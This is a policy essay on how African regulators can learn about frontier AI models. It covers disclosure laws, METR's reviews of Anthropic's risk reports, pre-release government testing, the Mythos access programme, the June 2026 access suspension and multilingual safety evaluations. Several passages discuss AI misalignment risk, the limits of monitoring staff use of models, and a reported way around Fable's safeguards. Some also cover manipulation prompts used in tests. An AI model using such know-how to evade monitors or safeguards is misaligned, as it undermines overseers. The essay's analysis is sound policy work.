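Everyone has the lowest level of access, which is reading what developers publish, but developers now publish less than they did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though the two figures aren't fully comparable because the 2025 edition added new questions and new companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle.

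Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. The two lowest-scoring companies share nothing about their data, their models' risks or how they reduce them, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. The institute concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, because the industry as a whole has little incentive to be open.

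Developers that sell mainly to other businesses also seem to disclose more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* compares four such companies with nine that serve consumers, either exclusively or alongside businesses. On questions about how they build their models, the four earned about five times as many points on average. One reason may be that business customers ask harder questions before they sign. ChatGPT, which a student in Accra might use, comes from the less open group.

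The Index has limits as a tool for regulators. It measures how much a company discloses, so a company could score well with an unsafe model. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* records that seven of the 13 companies wrote their own transparency reports; the researchers compiled the others, including those for Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The models scored, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are also several generations old. Still, a procurement officer in Lusaka could already send the Index's questions to a supplier.

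### What the law compels

Three foreign laws require developers to disclose some information they would otherwise keep private. Under each law, the more useful material tends to go to the authority in the jurisdiction that passed it.

| Law | Anyone can read | Only the authority receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training content | Technical documentation, including evaluation results, on request; reports of serious incidents |
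| California's SB 53 | The developer's safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments for internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A safety framework on the Californian pattern | Reports of safety incidents |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the European market before the duties began. The rules cover any developer that places a model on that market, including Alibaba and OpenAI.

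The technical documentation would contain answers to several questions an African regulator might have. It describes where the training data came from, how the developer selected it and how much computing power the training used. For models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the documentation must also include the evaluation strategy and results. Developers of these models must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. This information goes to the Commission's AI Office, which can share confidential material with a non-EU authority only under a confidentiality arrangement. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duty.

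The Act also gives businesses that build on a model a right to information about its capabilities and limits. A Kenyan company that sells its product in Europe could use that right and, if its contract allows, share some of what it learns with its regulator in Kenya. The right probably doesn't extend to Kenyan companies with no European business.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes more information public. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, describes the role of any outside evaluators and lists the languages the model supports. An official in Banjul can check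 whether Mandinka is listed, but a model can support a language without anyone having tested its safeguards in that language.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives some legal backing to the assumption that developers do not lie outright. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and these reports are exempt from public records requests. Most African authorities will see no more of them than the anonymised summary that the office is to publish each year from 2027.

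These duties are aimed at disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A mobile-money scam that empties a few thousand accounts in Kampala would fall far below those thresholds. Anthropic's bioweapon filters missed its contractors' chats for eleven months, but this failure also does not appear to count as a critical safety incident, which mostly requires actual harm or a model that escapes or deceives its developer.

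Companies also have considerable freedom over what goes into the framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its older safety policy has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the arrangement as necessary flexibility and points out that the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. When a company is reported to comply with its own framework, regulators abroad should therefore read the framework too.

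New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later brought it closer to California's law. When the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Congress could still override both state laws. According to thezvi, a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would replace significant parts of state law. African regulators have no vote on these laws, although the public documents they read depend on them.

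Stock market listings provide another source of information about developers. Anthropic has filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator that anyone can read. Prospectuses are written for investors, so they are more likely to cover lawsuits and competition than a model's test results in Hausa. However, misleading investors carries legal penalties that publishing a careless blog post may not.

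### What the public version left out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) can help a regulator in Nairobi judge how much it misses by reading only published documents, because somebody has read both the public and non-public versions. The report came out in August and assessed the company's models as of 15 July. The public edition is long and, by the industry's standards, candid, and it covers both released and unreleased models. A detailed appendix describes how the company monitors its staff's use of its models and includes a section on the limitations of that monitoring.

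In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal edition of that section for METR. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as low. The reviewers' best guess was that this rating was right, but some of the examples Anthropic had withheld from the public edition led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

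The missing evidence was less favourable than the published evidence, which is close to what Milgrom's model of disclosure would predict. This does not prove that Anthropic hid the examples because they were unflattering, since describing what a monitor missed could also help someone evade it. Either way, a reader of the public edition would have overestimated how well the monitoring worked.

The reviewers' reasons matter even more to a regulator than their verdict. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An assurance based on limited ability weakens as models become more capable. If a ministry in Gaborone had applied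 August's "low" rating to a model released in November, it would have been relying on the part of the argument most likely to be out of date.

The reviewers saw only the unredacted report and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. Their terms let Anthropic veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Reading the one unredacted document was only a small step beyond public access, but it was enough to change their view of the monitoring.

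In a separate, more detailed inquiry, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees between mid-August and late October. The public edition of the August report described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the less definite private edition put the central estimate just below a factor of two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

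METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had already objected that the February edition of the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

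Most readers still can't check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR did keep the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures at least let readers lower their confidence when something important is missing. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text flags it.

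METR doesn't take payment from the companies, but it relies on them for access and free use of their models, which could make it reluctant to antagonize them. Its reviews have been fairly blunt so far. A bigger limitation for an African reader is that METR's reviews of Anthropic deal with sabotage and runaway research, so a regulator worried about loan decisions in Lusaka would find little in them to act on.

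### Are the reasons for secrecy good?

Developers give three main reasons for withholding information: rivals could copy it, attackers could exploit it, and it could help people misuse the model or build a dangerous one faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the first and third as reasons for the November redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster, worsening the risks METR worries about.

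That is a reasonable case for withholding research methods, but a weaker one for withholding the company's own estimate of the result. The more hesitant estimate in the private edition doesn't reveal those methods, and its wording became public in November even though Anthropic had the right to redact it. It is hard to see what the company protected by publishing the firmer sentence in August. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had commercial reasons to be careful about what it published, whether or not they affected this decision.

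Each reason is stronger for some items than for others. Security is a very good reason to keep the weights of a closed model secret, since a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Misuse is a good reason to withhold the exact prompts that defeat a bioweapon filter. Neither is a strong reason to withhold the number of safety tests a model failed, the share of Hausa in its training data or the number of Nigerians who use it. Those figures may be commercially sensitive, but banks and telephone companies routinely give their regulators similar ones.

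Publishing a working attack on a safeguard is dangerous, but much less so after the developer has fixed the fault. Software companies often handle security flaws with a private warning first and a public account later. Anthropic similarly disclosed the lapse in its filters about four months after it ended. A late account would still be useful to most African authorities because it would show which safeguards tend to fail.

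Developers can also keep information from the public while sharing it with some governments. Kolt and colleagues propose that details of how developers train and deploy models should go only to governments, and that information about risk assessments, incidents and safeguards should also go to independent experts and other developers. They admit that the two categories overlap, since a description of a safeguard can reveal how the model works. A developer could fairly refuse to send such a description to an office that can't store it securely. It could still send that office the number of failed safety tests, because a leak would embarrass the company but be of little use to an attacker.

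## Which governments see models before release

The British and American governments test some frontier models weeks before public release, under agreements with the developers. A government that no developer has a reason to work with learns about a model when everyone else does. A similar problem arises when a developer decides that a model is too dangerous for general release and chooses who may use it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with a model that had exceptional hacking skills, and South Africa's banks and regulators initially had no access.

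### Testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models. In August 2024 the American institute, then under another name, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Before release, the developer gives the institute access to an early version, and the institute's staff look for dangerous abilities and try to get past the safeguards. The developer learns what they found before it decides whether to release the model. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can refuse to take part, and it can release the model whatever the testers conclude.

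In the weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, testers from the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic itself spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of the abilities the safeguards block.

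Early testing also lets a government check a developer's claims before it warns anyone. On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking, the British government published an open letter about it. The government's institute had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before, the South African news site TechCentral reported. A week later, the South African Reserve Bank told TechCentral that it was monitoring developments around the model and would not comment further.

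The US government made its own arrangements more formal that spring. In early May it announced that it would evaluate large technology companies' new models before release, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats*. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they can choose together with the government.

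In the text of Trump's AI order, the government's 30 days with a model run up to its release to trusted partners. Those partners get the model before the public does, so the government's lead over an ordinary user could be much longer than 30 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) instead describes the 30 days as running up to public release. A draft rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm.

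The order makes no provision for foreign governments, but it directs officials to help American community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A small bank in Kansas may therefore get help that a much larger bank in Nairobi would have to negotiate for itself. The order doesn't require trusted partners to be American, but the US government would have a say in choosing them. Because the benchmark is classified, a regulator in Accra can't find out how close a model came to the threshold.

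Kenya was the only African country among the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024. Membership does not in itself give Kenya access to unreleased models. The network is a forum for comparing methods and running joint exercises, the first of which used models that were already public. The British and American institutes get unreleased models through their own dealings with each developer, and shared membership does not allow them to pass that access on to Kenya.

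British or American testers could still share their findings with Kenyan colleagues, but only as far as their agreements with the developer allow. Access under the US order, for instance, is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Kenya's seat is probably more useful for gaining expertise, since its officials can learn from people who test frontier models professionally.

### Who got Mythos

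Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after a leak had revealed it in late March. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Press reports usually put the number of organisations with access at about 40. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme that granted the access, lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company later gave the total as roughly 50.

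The model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The ability to find such flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so Anthropic planned to let defenders use the model first and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

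Capitec, South Africa's largest retail bank by number of customers, applied to join. By 22 April it had cleared an initial stage with Amazon Web Services and was talking to Anthropic directly. Its chief executive, Graham Lee, told TechCentral that banks once had months to install fixes for new flaws, then weeks, and that the time was still shrinking. Lee approved of giving defenders the model before the rest of the world, although Capitec was still waiting for it. Standard Bank was following the model through public information, but it also had security suppliers who were testing frontier tools, so a large bank can learn something indirectly through its suppliers.

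South Africa's banking and insurance supervisor, the Prudential Authority, sent a notice to every institution it oversees, warning of a material shift in cyber risk and the weakness of defences built on periodic scans and manual fixes. Moonstone's *Prudential Authority warns of AI-accelerated cyber attacks* dates the notice to 24 April, only 17 days after Anthropic's announcement. A regulator can issue a general warning without access to the model, but telling a bank which systems to repair first is much harder without information from someone who has used it.

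Access spread unevenly after that. Anthropic gave British banks access to Mythos at the end of April, Computer Weekly reported, and the European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an access agreement. Between those dates, Anthropic agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely, according to *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. The US government therefore had some influence over the company's decisions about foreign access.

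On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) doesn't name the countries, but it says that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. South Africa has a little over 60 million people, so a bank that serves only South Africans couldn't reach that figure, while a cloud company or a maker of banking software easily could. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with a limited programme, but it favours global suppliers over institutions that are very important to one country.

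American regulators were not guaranteed access either. In April, the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury summoned the heads of the largest banks to warn them about Mythos. The Federal Reserve then went without the model for at least three months, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Some of the banks it supervises, including JPMorganChase, had been using Mythos since the spring.

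### The briefing for financial regulators

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, is the best-documented route by which an African government might have learned more. South Africa is its only African member country. TechCentral reported in May that South Africa's representatives are Lesetja Kganyago, governor of the Reserve Bank, and Duncan Pieterse, head of the national treasury.

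The FSB discussed Mythos in mid-April, amid concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Tiff Macklem, the Canadian central banker who leads the FSB's work on monitoring risks, promised to share what was available "so that everybody is working with the right information". A month later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to brief the FSB's members on the weaknesses Mythos had found. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, had asked for the briefing.

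No public source confirms that the briefing took place. FSB members met in London on 1 June, and the FSB (2026) reported that frontier models had worried regulators and that rushed or careless repairs could add to the problem. Its statement doesn't mention Anthropic, but regulators often keep such briefings private, so the omission is weak evidence either way. If Kganyago or Pieterse did hear from Anthropic at that meeting, they heard more than six weeks after the British government had published its own test result.

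The Reserve Bank warned in its June stability review that Mythos Preview increased the threat of cyber incidents affecting critical systems, according to Business Day's *Kganyago reiterates warning about risks from AI, crypto assets* (2026). The bank could have based this warning on Anthropic's announcement alone, so it doesn't show whether the bank had received anything more.

Other African authorities depend on the FSB's regional groups. Its group for sub-Saharan Africa includes the central banks of Angola, Botswana, Ghana, Kenya and Zambia, and the Bank of Central African States. Kganyago co-chairs the group, so the information could have passed through it from South Africa to the other members. When the group met in Mauritius in July, the topics included cross-border payments, stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency) and extreme weather, according to the FSB (2026). Neither that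 account nor the one from the host, the Bank of Mauritius' *Financial Stability Board Regional Consultative Group for Sub-Saharan Africa Convenes in Mauritius* (2026), mentions AI. However, the members reviewed the FSB's work on emerging vulnerabilities, and Mythos may have come up there. The group later met in Maseru, and the FSB's *Cyber Resilience* page lists that meeting.

In late August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20's finance ministers that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, as Seers reported for Reuters. The letter also called for safe and responsible release "on a global basis" (FSB, 2026). But the FSB is a body of financial authorities and cannot require a developer in San Francisco to brief the Bank of Ghana.

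### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government about its two strongest models, Fable 5, which had been public for less than a week, and Mythos 5, which was available only to a few partners. Anthropic said the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Americans could in principle have kept their access, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Its other models stayed online.

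The order's terms are known mainly from Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the government had not disclosed the text. A US official did confirm to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown officials how to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

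Yasmine Abdillahi wrote for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that three days later African governments "were reading the news on Monday morning". Abdillahi gives no source, but the claim is plausible because Anthropic itself had no advance notice. Rich allies also lost access. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against relying on too few models (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis, warns of AI*). British testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Britain lost access on the same evening as Botswana. Seeing a model early gives a government information about it but does not guarantee that its banks can keep using it.

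Americans regained some access sooner. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) describes them as a group of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards, and Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide the next day.

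The suspension probably did little direct damage in Africa, because few institutions anywhere depended on models this new. It matters more as a precedent. Abdillahi compares it to US policy in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a munition and American companies sold deliberately weakened security products abroad. If export controls on AI became permanent, African customers might likewise get a weaker model than American ones. Abdillahi wants African governments to negotiate over access as a bloc.

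Regulators can prepare for another suspension without confidential information about the model. A legal note on Mondaq about South African organisations suggests that boards ask how dependent their organisation is on one AI provider, how quickly it could respond if the provider withdrew a model, and whether it has tested switching to another. The note also warns that a US restriction would probably not automatically excuse a supplier under a standard force majeure clause, which covers events outside a party's control. A bank supervisor could ask every lender the same questions.

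The suspension also makes the American framework look less voluntary. The order of 2 June says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, but ten days later the government used a different power to take two released models off the market. A developer that can suddenly lose its best product has a strong reason to show Washington the next one early, and neither Kenya nor South Africa can give it a comparable reason.

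### Should fewer governments have access?

One reason to restrict a model like Mythos is that attackers can use it to find the same software flaws that defenders look for. Each additional organization that holds it gives thieves and dishonest employees another opportunity to misuse it, and the risk is greater at a government office with weak security. Restriction also gives developers time to repair shared software. By early June, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. When the maintainers of Linux fix one of these, a bank in Windhoek that runs Linux can install the same repair as JPMorganChase, even if it has never had access to the model.

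This argument justifies only a fairly short delay. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) likewise warned that containment would be temporary and could not replace lasting defences.

Excluded countries face the risk without advance warning. The International Monetary Fund thought that emerging and developing economies might be disproportionately exposed, because they have fewer resources and attackers look for weak defences. Once a maintainer publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new, identify the flaw and target anyone who hasn't updated. Banks with advance notice can have staff ready to install the fix that day, which may make banks without notice easier targets by comparison.

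A bank that is slow to repair flaws may not need Mythos, though. By June, Anthropic thought that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck in cybersecurity. South Africa's Prudential Authority had already warned in April that frontier AI shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack, as Moonstone reported. Such a bank would probably gain more from faster repairs than from using Mythos to look for new flaws. This weakens the case for giving every central bank the model and is a further reason to tell them all how much less time their lenders have to make repairs.

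Much of the disagreement goes away if access to the model is treated separately from information about it. Anthropic had good reason to be slow in giving Mythos to new institutions, including Capitec, but much less reason to delay briefing their regulators. A briefing can cover how fast the model turns a known flaw into an attack, which kinds of system it handles best and how quickly banks should install patches, without helping attackers much. By mid-May the company had agreed to give high-level briefings to some organisations outside the United States, including the European Commission, while still following the White House's request on distribution. Including a few African central banks in one of those briefings would have taken little extra effort.

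Anthropic has since acknowledged part of the problem. In October it listed unequal access to cyber-defence tools among the risks that AI poses to banks, according to Bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026). The same month it opened an expanded programme with three levels of access. Security teams can apply, including a capable team at a bank in Nairobi. However, the programme supplies tools, so a central bank that mainly wants advance notice of the next model like Mythos would still have to request that separately.

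## Whether safety tests done abroad hold in African conditions

Even if Zambia's health ministry received all of a developer's test results weeks before release, it would still have to work out whether they applied in Zambia. Portability is the degree to which a test result from one setting holds in another, and it varies a lot from test to test. A score for hacking ability is highly portable, because a model that can find a flaw in Linux in San Francisco can find the same flaw in a Zambian hospital's copy. A score for refusing to write scam messages in English is much weaker evidence that the model will refuse to write them in Bemba. When a score does hold, the consequences may still differ, because the hospital may take longer to repair its systems.

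### The same model in a different clinic

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) divides risk into three parts. A hazard is the source of danger, such as a model that sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a drug. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the danger do harm, such as a clinic with nobody to check the dose. Exposure is how much people and systems come into contact with both. Testing a model in isolation measures only the hazard.

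The other two parts can matter more. Suppose that a model recommends a dangerous dose in one in every 1,000 answers, wherever it is used. A pharmacist in a Birmingham hospital catches 95 per cent of these mistakes, while a nurse working alone in a rural Rwandan clinic catches half. (These figures are invented.) For every 100,000 answers, five dangerous doses get through in the hospital and 50 in the clinic. If the hospital consults the model for one patient in ten and the clinic for every patient, the risk per patient is 100 times as high in the clinic. The developer's test would correctly give the model the same score in both places.

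Ireri and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage. Only 40 per cent of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, partly to relieve the shortage of health workers. The shortage also strengthens the case for using the model, since some patients would otherwise get no advice. A useful test would compare the model's mistakes with what happens in the same clinic without it.

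AI can harm people who have never used it. Ireri and colleagues give the example of AI-written incitement that reaches offline communities by radio, text message or word of mouth. A developer may test an AI agent assuming that a person will approve its riskier actions, but nobody can approve them when the connection drops. The paper therefore recommends systems that stay safe without constant human oversight.

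The paper draws a parallel with the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, which applied much the same strategy around the world, with heavy use of spraying. It succeeded in many regions but failed in others, including Africa, where health services were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went into eradication. The paper treats the hazard as identical everywhere, which oversimplifies slightly because Africa's main malaria mosquitoes are unusually good at spreading the disease. Still, the planners' good evidence that their method worked came from places where conditions were different.

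### Which disasters count as severe

Ireri and colleagues define a severe AI risk as a material risk of critical harm from a frontier system. Critical harm means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or that a country loses the equivalent of 5 per cent of its annual gross domestic product. Hundreds of deaths or grave injuries within a few weeks also qualify.

The harm must meet two further conditions. Amplification means that it would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI, and suddenness means that it arrives too fast for a society's usual ways of coping. A thousand deaths spread over a decade would therefore not count.

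The amplification condition is awkward to apply. A theft qualifies if a criminal gang could have stolen 4 per cent of GDP without AI and steals 6 per cent with it. It doesn't qualify if those figures are 5.5 and 9 per cent, even though AI added more to the damage. Ireri and colleagues chose a strict condition so that scarce resources go where AI matters most, but a regulator would probably want to know about both thefts.

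A threshold for severe harm is more useful set as a share of GDP than in dollars. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A $200 billion loss would be more than a year and a half of Kenya's GDP, which is about $130 billion, but less than 6 per cent of Britain's, which is about $3.6 trillion. A threshold of 5 per cent of GDP would be $180 billion in Britain, so OpenAI's threshold is about right for an economy of that size, but in Kenya it would be $6.5 billion.

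The $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53 is much lower. It is less than 1 per cent of Kenya's GDP, but 5 per cent of GDP for a $20 billion economy. Malawi's economy is smaller than that. If its GDP is about $12 billion, a loss of 5 per cent would be $600 million, which is severe by this measure but below California's threshold. São Tomé and Príncipe's GDP is about $822 million, so 5 per cent is about $41 million, and a disaster there could destroy a full year's output without reaching the threshold.

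The table applies the three definitions to invented disasters. It assumes that each disaster is sudden, would not have happened without frontier AI and, where money is lost, destroys property in a single incident.

| Disaster | Ireri and colleagues | California | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 million loss in Malawi (about 6% of GDP) | Counts | Missed | Missed |
| $3 billion loss in Kenya (2.3%) | Missed | Counts | Missed |
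| $10 billion loss in Kenya (7.7%) | Counts | Counts | Missed |
| 60 deaths in one incident, in any country | Missed | Counts | Missed |
| $200 billion loss in Britain (5.6%) | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A few thousand emptied mobile-money accounts | Missed | Missed | Missed |

No single definition covers everything a regulator in Nairobi would care about. A threshold set as a percentage of GDP protects small economies but would be looser than OpenAI's figure for economies larger than Britain's, so a developer that wanted to protect both should use whichever threshold is lower. GDP is also a crude measure, because it counts a year's output, while a disaster may destroy savings or buildings that took decades to accumulate. California's definition, by contrast, counts damage to property or its loss, so a month without mobile payments might not qualify even if businesses lost a great deal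 of income.

A lower threshold might not require different tests. OpenAI already tracks hacking ability because a skilled hacker could do serious damage in a rich country, and the results are useful to Kenya too. Lowering the threshold would matter most for attacks that a large American bank would stop but a water utility in Malawi would not. A model might be able to carry out those attacks well before it reached the level of ability that worries the company.

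### Do models go wrong in African ways?

Ireri and colleagues ask whether misalignment, a danger that comes from the model itself, could arise in distinctively African ways, and conclude that it probably could not. The mathematics of training and the basic designs of models are the same everywhere. The data differ, but a model that behaves badly on unfamiliar data has a general weakness that any sufficiently unfamiliar setting could reveal. African conditions are therefore more likely to expose failures that could also occur elsewhere than to create new kinds.

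The argument is sound about mechanisms, but it is partly a matter of definition, because almost any failure looks universal if it is described abstractly enough. A model whose safety training fails only when someone writes in Hausa has a universal flaw in this sense, but the people harmed will mostly live in Nigeria and Niger. The conclusion still gives developers a selfish reason to test in African settings, because a fault that appears there first may later affect users in California.

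### What the joint exercises found

Of the factors that affect whether safety tests carry over to new settings, researchers have measured language best. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of widely used ones. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and tests for the most serious dangers are especially concentrated in English.

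The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that local conditions can change how dangerous an answer is. An answer that seems low-risk elsewhere might give an attacker real help in a country with weak controls on access to biological materials. Translating an English test would not reveal this difference.

Two joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes provide government evidence on an African language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier one, whose results the institutes first published in June 2025. The institutes took about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to manipulate a model into ignoring its instructions, and translated them, in some cases only partly, into nine other languages, including Kiswahili. Singapore's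 institute ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and a third model marked the answers. Staff at the national institutes then checked the marking by hand, with Kenya's institute responsible for Kiswahili.

The overall results were fairly reassuring. Across all the languages, people judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's, and every language came within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. But in Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category, and on attempts at manipulation at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. A regulator in Nairobi therefore couldn't assume that one model's Kiswahili result applied to another model, or that a good average meant good results in every category. English did worse than the other languages on privacy.

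The Kenyan team's notes give details about the answers that the percentages don't show. Some answers mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the prompt or responded to a different question. Others gave part of a harmful procedure before pointing out that it was illegal. One answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the automated marker recorded that the model had not refused.

Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative. The analysis used a single run for each language, and few people checked each one. The prompts were first written in English, so they were unlikely to include a scam that exists only in East Africa. Both models date from 2024.

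The follow-up exercise tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, based on 156 tasks per model in each of nine languages. Kenya's team wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, with simulated tools for them. Writing tasks like these is one way to bring local knowledge into a test, though ten can't cover much of what a Kenyan fraud investigator knows.

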